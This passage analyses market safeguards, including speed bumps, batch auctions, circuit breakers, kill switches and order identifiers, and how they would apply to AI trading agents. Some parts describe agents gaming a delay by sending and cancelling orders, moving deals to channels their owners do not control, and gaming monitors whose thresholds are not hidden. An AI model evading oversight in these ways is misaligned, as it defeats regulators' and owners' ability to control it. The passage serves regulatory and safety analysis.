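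Race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. The average cost of trading immediately was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

The count of races is solid evidence, though it depends on how close together messages must be to count as one race. With a window of up to 3 milliseconds, races made up 44% of volume. The 17% figure holds only if market makers would pass on everything they saved, and the $5 billion figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015. Budish helped to devise the main remedy, so he has a stake in the problem being large.

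### Speed bumps

IEX, a US share exchange, has the best-known speed bump. Incoming messages pass through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre, which causes most of a 350-microsecond delay. The bump is symmetric, so it delays everyone's messages equally, including cancellations. It does not help the market maker in the example above, because the same message would still arrive first, 350 microseconds later.

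IEX's delay protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts as prices elsewhere change. IEX's *The Speed Bump* explains that the exchange receives other venues' prices without the delay. If a pegged bid stands at $10.00 when the price elsewhere falls to $9.98, a fast trader may try to sell at $10.00, but the exchange lowers the bid to $9.98 while the trader's order is still in the coil. IEX's co-founder Bollerman describes this protection against outdated prices as one of the bump's two main purposes in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*.

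The design of a delay seems to matter more than its length. Zhu (2022) found that market quality improved after IEX introduced its speed bump, but that a very similar speed bump at NYSE American had a very different effect because of a few design differences.

An asymmetric speed bump delays only some messages, usually orders that would trade immediately. The market maker in the example could then cancel at once while the nine buyers waited. A random bump varies the delay from order to order. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list these designs among others:

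| Venue | Who waits | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEX (US) | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | Traders who take waiting orders | 1–3 milliseconds, random |
| Thomson Reuters (US) | Everyone, except when cancelling | 0–3 milliseconds |
| Eurex (Germany) | Traders who take waiting orders | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Asymmetric bumps can protect market makers too well. An investor who buys the same share on several exchanges at once gives market makers on TSX Alpha a millisecond or more to notice the trades elsewhere and cancel their quotes. Khapko and Zoican cite one study that found less liquidity after Alpha's bump began and another that found no effect across the market. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so neither study isolates the bump's effect. In a crash, the same delay would help market makers withdraw their bids before sell orders arrived.

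Khapko and Zoican also ran a laboratory market to test whether bumps reduce spending on speed. They divided 56 students into groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, the three raced for a trade worth 100 coins while a computer, playing the market maker, tried to cancel it. Beforehand, each student received 10 or 20 coins and could spend any part of them on faster average reactions. With no bump, students spent 75% of this money on speed. Symmetric bumps made little difference, and asymmetric ones reduced spending by only 20%. Random bumps did no better or worse than fixed ones, although in theory they might have encouraged spending, since a rival could draw a longer delay.

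The rules of the game explain why the race survived. All reaction times were random (exponentially distributed), with an average of 1/λ₁ seconds for the first student, 1/λ₂ and 1/λ₃ for the others and 1/μ for the computer. Under an asymmetric delay of Δ seconds, the first student's chance of winning is

*e^(−μΔ) × λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + μ)*

The delay affects only the first factor, the chance that the computer has not cancelled when the delay ends. It makes the prize less valuable, but the students still have to race each other for it. If the computer takes five seconds on average to cancel and the delay is also five seconds, the first factor is 0.37, and the remaining 37 coins are still worth racing for.

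Real market makers react much faster relative to the delay. With an average reaction of 100 microseconds and a delay of 1 millisecond, the factor is about 0.00005, so there is almost nothing to win. The 20% figure therefore probably understates the effect of an asymmetric bump on races on the exchange that adopts it. But firms would still want speed for races on other exchanges, so their total spending might hardly fall.

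### Frequent batch auctions

Cramton and colleagues would prefer to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders over an interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price.

Suppose the exchange has collected bids for 300 shares at $10.03 and 300 at $10.01, and offers to sell 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $10.01. At $10.01, buyers want 600 shares and sellers offer 500, so 500 trade at that price. Fewer would trade at any other price. Buyers who bid $10.03 get all 300 of their shares but pay only $10.01, and those who bid $10.01 split the remaining 200.

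Arriving early in the interval earns nothing. A speed advantage helps only if news comes so late that the faster trader can still react before the auction and the slower one can't. If one trader needs 0.9 milliseconds and another needs 1, the news has to arrive between 1 and 0.9 milliseconds before the auction. In general, with an advantage of δ and an interval of τ, this happens in a fraction

*δ/τ*

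of cases. With δ = 0.1 milliseconds and τ = 100 milliseconds, the advantage matters once in 1,000 times, whereas under continuous trading it would win every race. A lead of 10 microseconds, the upper end of the typical London margin, would matter once in 10,000 times.

Batching also makes snipers compete on price. When nine firms in one auction want the same 1,000 shares and know the shares are worth $10.05, any firm that bids only $10.00 will lose to a higher bid. The firms therefore bid the price up towards $10.05, and the market maker who sells at that price loses almost nothing.

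Delays and batching work whether or not anyone understands the agents. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, point out that adaptive agents may learn whatever a venue's rules reward, including racing. Batching removes most of the reward for racing. They also acknowledge a drawback of batching, that prices no longer adjust continuously.

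The argument for batching is stronger than the evidence for it. Khapko and Zoican cite a laboratory study in which batching improved liquidity, but they note that it would require overhauling trading systems, while a speed bump is easy to add. *Libra* (2019), which analyzed two years of trading on a currency exchange, found that longer batches let slower firms compete on equal terms with faster ones. The change mainly affected firms that competed in more than 1,000 races a week, so most traders might barely notice it.

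### Delays too short for supervisors

A delay or interval can end a race between traders if it is long compared with the differences in their speed, which are often microseconds. Giving supervisors time to act requires one that is long compared with human reaction times. Johnson compares IEX's 350-microsecond delay with the roughly one second a person needs to react, which is nearly 2,900 times as long.

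A delay also does not slow a faulty agent down. The agent in the earlier loss estimate would still send 1,000 orders a second through IEX's coil, and each would arrive 350 microseconds later. Even a supervisor who could see orders enter the coil and cancel them there would gain only 350 microseconds, which would save $70 of the $200,000 the agent loses each second.

Batching gives supervisors slightly more time. In the crash version of the loop-gain example, ten rounds of selling took a twentieth of a second. If agents could react only after auctions held every 100 milliseconds, ten rounds would take a second. That is still barely enough time for a person to notice, and by then the price would have fallen by more than $5. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batched markets should be less prone to small flash crashes because they would attract more waiting orders.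 That is plausible, since more bids would lower the gain, but the benefit would come from a deeper order book rather than from extra time for supervisors.

### Mandatory delays for AI agents

In a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues suggest, among other controls, mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. The delays are meant to give providers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and to slow and damp feedback between agents. In the report's example, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy or insurance seller, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents all switch again. Reid and colleagues do not say how long the delay should be. For the idea, they cite *An Economy of AI Agents*, in which Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how to protect an economy of opaque agents against such fragility but leave the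 question open.

A delay of milliseconds would be pointless because it would barely affect the agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026) puts the response time of even lightweight language models at hundreds of milliseconds. A delay that helped people would have to last at least several seconds, and often minutes.

A ten-second delay could in principle prevent the whole $2 million loss in the earlier estimate, if somebody stopped the agent within ten seconds. But that person would have to recognize the fault from the waiting orders alone. If the fault showed only in the orders' effects, 10,000 more orders would already be waiting when the first one took effect, and somebody would have to cancel them as well as stop the agent.

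Delays slow feedback but may not damp it. Suppose 100 agents notice that a share is too expensive, and ten sales would correct the price. Without a delay, the first ten agents sell, and the other 90 see the new price and don't sell. With a ten-second delay and a hidden queue, all 100 send orders before any takes effect, and the price falls far too low. Showing agents the queue would help, but it would also let them trade ahead of each other's orders. Johnson warned in 2017 that nobody knew how deliberate delays would affect the whole system, and that delays affecting many agents at once might cause extreme behaviour.

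Staggering agents' actions might work better than delaying them all equally, because an equal delay leaves their orders bunched together. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 language-model agents, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. An equal delay would have postponed the selling without reducing it. Spreading the orders out would give buyers time to come in between them, but enough agents could still overwhelm the buyers, so a regulator relying on staggering would have to know roughly how many agents there were.

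Agents could also learn to get around a delay. If cancellations took effect immediately, an agent could send a buy order and a sell order every second and cancel any it no longer wanted just before they reached the market. This would let it trade on fresh information despite the delay. Delaying cancellations as well would prevent this, but it would leave market makers stuck with outdated prices for ten seconds.

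#### Moving to venues without delays

Traders could also leave. A buyer who has to wait ten seconds doesn't know what the price will be when the order is executed, so a rival venue that trades immediately would be more attractive. Past speed bumps were too short to be much evidence of how many traders would leave. *Speed Bump Wars Ahead?* (Flanagan, 2016) reports that IEX had only about 1% to 1.5% of the market in August 2016, but IEX had not yet opened as a full exchange. Its larger rivals were considering speed bumps of their own, so they evidently did not expect a 350-microsecond delay to drive customers away.

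Exchanges are unlikely to adopt a delay of several seconds voluntarily. Khapko and Zoican note that exchanges design speed bumps to gain a competitive advantage. Markets Media reported that US SEC staff regarded delays as negligible only if they were shorter than a millisecond. A regulator would therefore have to make a supervisory delay compulsory on every venue it oversees, and trading could still move abroad or to crypto markets.

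Language-model agents can move even more easily, because they are not tied to one venue's software. Reid and colleagues describe how another party can persuade an agent to continue a deal on a channel that the agent's owner does not control. Two agents could immediately agree on a price there and use the delayed marketplace only to complete the sale. A delay on the payment would be harder to avoid if the seller wanted ordinary money.

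Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, during which the person or firm behind an agent can still stop an agreed transaction. In their example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 after the agent has checked it, and the agent agrees to a price above the new limit. A one-day clearance period would give the company a good chance of noticing.

A day's wait is tolerable for server hardware, whose price seldom changes much overnight. The same wait on share purchases would let buyers back out whenever the price fell, so few people would sell. An emergency pause suits fast markets better because it interrupts trading only after something has gone wrong.

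## Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or restricts activity across a venue when a measurement crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops one agent, one firm's agents or a class of agents, and cancels their pending actions. Both are used when checks and rate limits have failed to prevent a problem.

The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what to measure, over what period, where to set the threshold, what to restrict and how to reopen trading. The US rule for individual shares, known as limit up-limit down, specifies all five.

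### Limit up-limit down

The SEC approved the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan in 2012 in response to the Flash Crash. Under the plan, the exchanges' data systems average a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes to get a reference price. Large companies' shares priced above $3 may not trade more than 5% above or below it, so if the reference price is $50, such a share can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. The band is 10% for most other shares.

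Suppose many agents start selling the share at once:

1. The lowest ask falls to $47.50, the bottom of the band, and the share enters a limit state. Anyone may still buy at $47.50, but nobody may trade below it.
2. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
3. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere the share trades. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes.
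4. The exchange holds an auction to reopen trading. If the auction price is $46, the new band runs from $43.70 to $48.30.

The band works immediately, like a pre-action check, while the pause takes at least 15 seconds to begin. In the crash version of the loop-gain example, a share that started at $50 would fall to $47.50 in the seventh round of selling, after about 35 milliseconds, and stop there. By then the sellers would have received about $156,000 less than at $50, but buyers would have 15 seconds, and then five minutes, to return.

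A slow fall may not trigger a pause because the band moves with the price. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the price stays inside the band. At that rate, a $50 share could fall to $37 in half an hour without a pause.

### Halting the whole market

Another rule stops trading in all US shares together. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* lists three thresholds, all measured from the S&P 500's close on the previous day:

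| Fall in the index | Level, if it had closed at 6,000 | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 5,580 | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | All trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

#### 24 August 2015

US shares plunged when the market opened on Monday, 24 August 2015. By 9:35, SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen as much as 7.8%, but the market-wide breaker did not trip. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, gives the likely reason. The S&P 500 was calculated from each share's latest price on its home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing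 prices, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%.

The missed alarm may have done no harm. SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, while a halt starting just before 9:35 would have lasted until almost 9:50.

The single-share rule tripped 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused. Market makers estimate a fund's value from the prices of its holdings, and nearly half of those holdings did not start trading on the New York exchange at the open. These delays cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, and Nasdaq opens its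 shares electronically at 9:30.

Pauses did not reliably bring buyers back. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 paused. Only 16 of these paused once, while 50 paused more than four times, including one that paused 11 times. IVV, an S&P 500 fund, paused twice, and between the pauses its bid-ask spread rose to more than 250 times its usual size. The spreads of SPY and another fund that tracks the same index were only about six times wider than usual. Five minutes without trading evidently did not repair IVV's order book. The pause may not have caused the problem, however, since Gerig and Murphy found that funds whose order books thinned most were five times as likely to pause as those whose books thinned least.

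#### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the breaker tripped on two of its first four days and that China quickly abolished it. On both days, 4 and 7 January, the index reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The trading day on 7 January lasted less than half an hour, including the 15-minute halt.

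*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to higher volatility.

The US had tried a similar design in 1997, with thresholds close to China's. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and FINRA, describes how a 4.5% fall in the Dow Jones index on 27 October that year stopped trading for 30 minutes. The market reopened at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the fall had reached about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low. Many also thought that they were too close together and that the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% the next year.

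#### March 2020

The current US breaker tripped four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Index crossed 7% at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and quoted prices soon became steadier. According to DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that on average selling pressure eased and returns stabilized after trading resumed. Exchanges run the breakers, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

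Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The exchanges' own data partly support him, suggesting that the market was still working when trading halted on 18 March. In the minutes before that halt, traders in most groups of securities were offering to buy and sell about as many shares at the best prices as in January, before the turmoil.

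The events also showed how a manual step can slow an automatic rule. The exchanges' computers halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, but CME, the main futures exchange, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and halted trading by hand about a minute after the index crossed the threshold. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME has since changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which lets share traders see a futures price before the reopening auctions.

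### The magnet effect

A breaker can also affect trading before it trips. If investors fear that a halt will stop them from selling, they may sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an investor can sell her shares now at a cost of $2,000, but expects to lose $10,000 if a halt stops her from selling. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 20%. In general, if selling costs *c* and being trapped costs *L*, she should sell when the probability of a halt, *p*, satisfies

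*p > c/L*

If the next threshold would close the market for the whole day, being trapped might cost her $40,000, and a 5% chance of it would be enough to make her sell. This is one reason thresholds that close the market are riskier than those that pause it. Trading agents could update their estimates of *p* continuously, and agents with similar models might all sell at nearly the same moment.

In the stable version of the loop-gain example, funds sold 600 shares for every cent the price fell, and the gain was 0.6. If fear of a halt adds sales of another 500 shares for every cent the price falls near the threshold, the gain rises to 1.1. A fall that would otherwise have died out then continues until the breaker trips.

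*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically, using a market in which investors trade to share risk. A halt forces them to keep their holdings for a while, whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, they want to hold fewer shares, so the price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers. The paper compares the same market with and without a breaker. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that the breaker tends to lower the price and make it more volatile, and that the extra volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

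They also tested the published model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and large falls became more likely. This fits the model, but markets usually become more volatile as they fall, even without a breaker, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern the threshold caused.

Other evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that share prices were drawn towards their daily ceilings, and that on one measure this pull was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering its circuit breaker. The result rests on a small group of shares. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found instead that trading calmed down as prices approached the daily limits on individual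 shares.

The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell by at most 6.1% on 11 March 2020 and 12.2% on 16 March, each time turning back before the next threshold. Two near misses are weak evidence, and the four halts don't settle the question either, because three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe the research as inconsistent. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have had to study limits on individual shares or futures, and many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a halt.

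The effect is plausible enough to influence how regulators design breakers. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% in one market and 2.5% in another. A 5% fall would almost never happen in the first market but would happen about once every 44 days in the second. A 5% breaker in the second market would therefore mostly interrupt ordinary trading and give investors frequent reasons to fear a halt.

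Regulators could also base the breaker on volatility instead of price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a volatility threshold reduces the magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad describe a proposal by the economist Madhavan to switch a troubled market to periodic auctions instead of halting it. Investors would have less reason to rush, because they could still sell in the next auction.

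Price bands restrict trading less than halts do, because trading can continue inside the band. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated both and found that they worked about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. With price bands, however, many sell orders piled up at the lower limit in the simulation. Limit up-limit down combines price bands with a trading pause, during which the exchange can try to clear such a pile in an auction.

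### False alarms and missed alarms

A price threshold triggers a circuit breaker based on the size of a fall, whether or not the fall has a good reason. In March 2020 prices fell because a pandemic was shutting down the economy, and the breaker tripped four times. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, and the breaker did not trip. The lowest threshold was then 10%, and it no longer applied so late in the day. Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, told the US Senate that only a 20% fall would have halted the market at that hour.

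Regulators have responded to each surprise by moving the circuit-breaker thresholds, raising them after the 1997 halts and lowering them after 2010. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962, so regulators have had few cases to learn from.

Despite these errors, thresholds on outcomes work on opaque agents, which is also the main advantage of pre-action checks. A share that falls from $50 to $47.50 reaches its limit whether the cause is a coding error, a learned strategy or a hundred sensible programs reacting to each other. The breaker also covers agents that did not exist when regulators wrote the rule.

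A circuit breaker is a poor substitute for pre-action checks because it acts only after some harm has occurred, and smaller harm may never trip it. A market worth $60 trillion has to lose $4.2 trillion before the 7% breaker trips. An ultrafast crash that lowers a share's price by 1% would normally stay inside a 5% band.

### Kill switches

A person or program has to decide when to use a kill switch and whom to stop. The firm that runs an agent is usually best placed to notice a fault, but stopping the agent costs the firm money, and its staff may want to find the cause first, as Knight Capital's staff did. At the average rate of loss during Knight's failure, stopping its router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

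It is therefore useful for others to have a switch too. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. They also require trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example when the firm's own systems have failed or a regulator has suspended it. Public authorities have less control over agents outside trading. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight of the kind the EU's AI Act provides does not equip regulators to intervene in agents' actions.

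*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that some automated oversight systems may need permission to stop agents, because these systems can react faster than any person. But letting more people or programs stop agents makes wrongful stops more likely. If 20 people or programs can each stop an agent, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or through a hack, the chance of at least one wrongful stop that year is about 18%.

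#### Positions and half-finished tasks

Cancelling an agent's orders leaves its existing positions in place. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares, and somebody stops it before it sells $10 million of futures to protect against a fall. If the market then drops 3%, its owner loses $300,000. Selling the shares at once would end the risk, but a large forced sale would push down the price. It is often better to let a person or a simple program take over and send only orders that reduce the position.

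Agents that do office work rarely hold trading positions, but they can leave tasks half finished. If somebody stops an agent after it has paid 200 of 500 invoices, and it has no record of which ones it paid, it could pay those 200 again when restarted. Software engineers avoid this by designing each step so that it either finishes or has no effect, and by recording it before the next step begins. A kill switch works much better on an agent built this way, so a regulator that requires the switch should probably require the design as well.

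Agents can also delegate work. If one agent gives tasks to five others, and each of those gives tasks to five more, stopping the first may leave the other 30 running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every process that an agent starts or hands to others. They also call for safe ways to resume the work if the stop proves unnecessary.

#### Stopping many agents at once

A regulator might discover a fault in a model that many trading firms use and want to stop every agent built on it. If those agents are market makers that supply half the bids in a market, using a kill switch could cause a crash, as losing half the bids did in the loop-gain example.

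Breeden mentions a related failure outside trading. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that was meant to protect computers but disabled large numbers of them around the world. Any control that reaches many systems at once can spread a mistake just as widely.

Stopping agents in stages would give operators time to notice side effects. If they stopped a tenth of the agents each minute, other firms could replace some of the missing bids. But the last group would keep running for nine minutes after the first had stopped. In that time, a single agent losing $200,000 a second would lose $108 million. Staged stops therefore suit slow faults. For fast ones, it would be safer to block the agents' sell orders first and leave their bids in place, although a faulty agent's bids may also be wrong.

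### Proposals for AI agents

In June 2026 Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need a new safeguard for AI, modelled on the circuit breaker or the kill switch, which could restrict or halt trading across the whole market when malfunctioning models set off a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of AI agents make them herd.

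In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and the way groups of agents interact.

The benefit of an AI-specific breaker is unclear, because a market-wide breaker already stops AI agents along with everyone else. A rule that applied only when AI had caused the fall would require someone to identify the cause within seconds, which took investigators months after the Flash Crash. A rule that stopped only AI agents would avoid this problem, but it would also remove their bids. An AI-specific breaker seems more useful in markets that lack a market-wide one, or for stopping a widely used model once its faults are clear.

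Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for "sandbox" economies, controlled online environments in which AI agents would trade goods, services and tasks with each other. Monitoring systems would check for volatility and other warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new software tools unusually fast.

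The response would have several tiers. For a local problem, the system might raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast agents or on one part of the market. For a serious problem, it could pause all non-essential activity. The proposal also includes separate limits on sudden growth in an agent's abilities. If an agent started creating many new agents, or its scores on standard tests jumped, the system could quarantine it and restrict its computing power. In an emergency, operators could disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

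Tiers are a sensible improvement on an all-or-nothing halt, because a false alarm at a low tier does little harm. An operator can set the first threshold low, accept frequent false alarms, and keep the full pause for rare cases. However, the paper gives no numerical thresholds, and somebody would have to decide in advance which activities are essential.

Reopening could be harder. US exchanges reopen after a set time, whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Under the DeepMind proposal, full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. With opaque agents, this might take weeks, and the pressure to restart would be intense. A better rule might be to reopen automatically with tighter limits, then relax them as investigators learn more.

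The paper also recommends hiding details of the monitoring system from agents so that they can't game it. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, since agents can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know. But they could infer the threshold from past halts, and cautious agents might leave earlier if they had to guess.

### Breakers where there is no price

Prices make circuit breakers fairly simple. A price changes within milliseconds of a trade, everyone can see it, and a fall directly measures a loss to somebody. Most AI agents work in places with no such number, so an operator would have to choose substitutes. Some possible examples:

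| Agents' work | What to measure | Innocent reason for a spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | Refunds per minute | A product recall |
| Shopping | Share of a shop's stock that agents have reserved | A popular sale |
| Programming | Files deleted per hour | A planned clean-up |
| Paying bills | Payments to new recipients | The end of the month |

Each measure needs a normal range, which takes time to establish and changes as people find new uses for agents. Activity can also look normal while agents do harm. If agents give customers bad medical advice, the number and length of conversations may not change. The first measurable sign might be complaints several weeks later, when a circuit breaker would be almost useless.

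More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Suppose a platform checks ten measures every second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The platform makes 864,000 checks a day, so it would have a false alarm nearly every day. It could instead use a more sensitive threshold, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, but act only if a measure crosses it in three consecutive seconds. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every three years. Real spikes often last longer than a second, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the third reading would also let the faulty agent from the earlier loss estimate lose another $400,000.

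Platforms would also need a substitute for the reopening auction. If 10,000 agents each add one task a second to a queue during a five-minute pause, three million tasks would be waiting at the end. If the platform can handle 20,000 tasks a second and new ones keep arriving at 10,000 a second, clearing the queue would take another five minutes. During that time the high rate of activity could trip the breaker again. The operator could prevent this by discarding outdated tasks and letting agents back in gradually, much as computers on the internet slowly raise their sending rate after losing packets.

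## Identity requirements

Under identity requirements, each action must carry a mark tying it to a registered agent, account or principal. This matters because a kill switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know which agent to stop. The mark may be a few extra digits in each order, so a venue can read it in far less than a millisecond, however opaque the agent is.

### What an identifier can name

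Regulators need different identifiers for different tasks. An identifier can refer to the principal, an account, an algorithm or model version, or a running instance, which is one copy of a program running on one computer.

| What it names | Example | What a regulator or venue can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | A fund management company | Hold the company liable; cap its total activity |
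| Account | One of the company's trading accounts | Check credit; cancel the account's waiting orders |
| Algorithm or model version | Version 3.2 of a selling program | Find and stop every copy of a faulty version |
| Running instance | The copy on one server | Stop that copy and leave the others running |

A control applied to the wrong identity can miss its target or stop too much. For example, a firm with 500 accounts can get around a rate limit that applies to each account separately. A venue that knows only the principal can't stop one bad program at a large bank without stopping the bank's other programs.

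Identifiers more specific than the firm's name would have helped Knight Capital's staff. All eight of the firm's servers ran the same router, so the firm's name on an order did not help locate the fault. A version identifier would have shown that the eighth server was running different code, and an instance identifier would have let staff stop that server alone. Instead, they removed the new code from the other seven, which made the problem worse.

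### Copies, updates and new agents

A copy of an agent is a new instance of the same version. An update changes the version. If an agent writes a new trading program and starts it, both the version and the instance are new, and people may not know about either.

People cannot register instances by hand as fast as agents can create them. If every instance started one more each second, a single agent would become 1,024 after ten seconds. Automatically giving each new instance an identifier and the name of its parent's principal is more practical. The principal normally stays the same as instances multiply, so the other names are best linked to it.

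Versions are harder to identify. For ordinary code, a firm can use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Altering a single character of the file changes the hash. But a language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored memory, so two agents built on the same model may behave quite differently. A firm that rents a model may not know when the supplier changes it.

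Several companies may have shaped one agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that rules based on supplier disclosure do not adequately solve it. An identifier that names one principal gives an injured party someone to pursue, but it does not show whether that principal, the model's developer or the supplier of a tool was at fault.

### Algorithm codes in EU order records

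EU trading venues have recorded the algorithms behind orders since January 2018. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 24.6.2016* (2016), a venue must record which member firm submitted each order and for which client. It must also record which person or algorithm at the firm made the investment decision and which was responsible for execution.

The program that decides on a trade can differ from the one that executes it. Suppose one program decides to sell 100,000 shares and another splits the sale into small orders. If the small orders arrive far too fast, the execution code identifies the program that probably needs fixing.

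The EU standard on transaction reports, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires a firm to assign a designation to any algorithm responsible for executing its trades. The designation must be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for another. Because firms choose the designations themselves, fifty firms that run the same supplier's program may give it fifty different ones. A regulator therefore can't find all the copies by searching the records and would have to ask the firms, which takes days.

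The order records identify only algorithms inside the member firm. If a client's own software decides to trade and sends the order through a broker, the venue records the client but not the software. When an order passes through a chain of intermediaries, the venue has to name only the client directly behind the member.

The venue keeps these records for regulators to request, and the standard does not require it to check a designation before accepting an order. The codes therefore help mostly with investigations. ESMA consulted on amendments to RTS 22 and RTS 24 but left both unchanged in its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025). It concluded that overlapping reporting rules needed a comprehensive review instead, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025).

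### India's rules for retail algorithms

India checks identifiers before orders trade. The country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set the rules for retail investors in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). They cover orders that reach a broker through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange instructions and data. The exchange must approve each algorithm that a broker offers and give it an identifier, which the broker attaches to every order. Exchanges must also be able to use a kill switch to stop orders with a particular identifier.

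Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains that an outside provider's identifier works across brokers. If 3,000 people use a faulty algorithm through 20 brokers, the exchange can in principle stop it for all of them at once. EU designations don't allow this. Neither system shows which algorithms share an underlying language model, so neither would reveal the kind of crowding that Ross and colleagues found among different companies' models.

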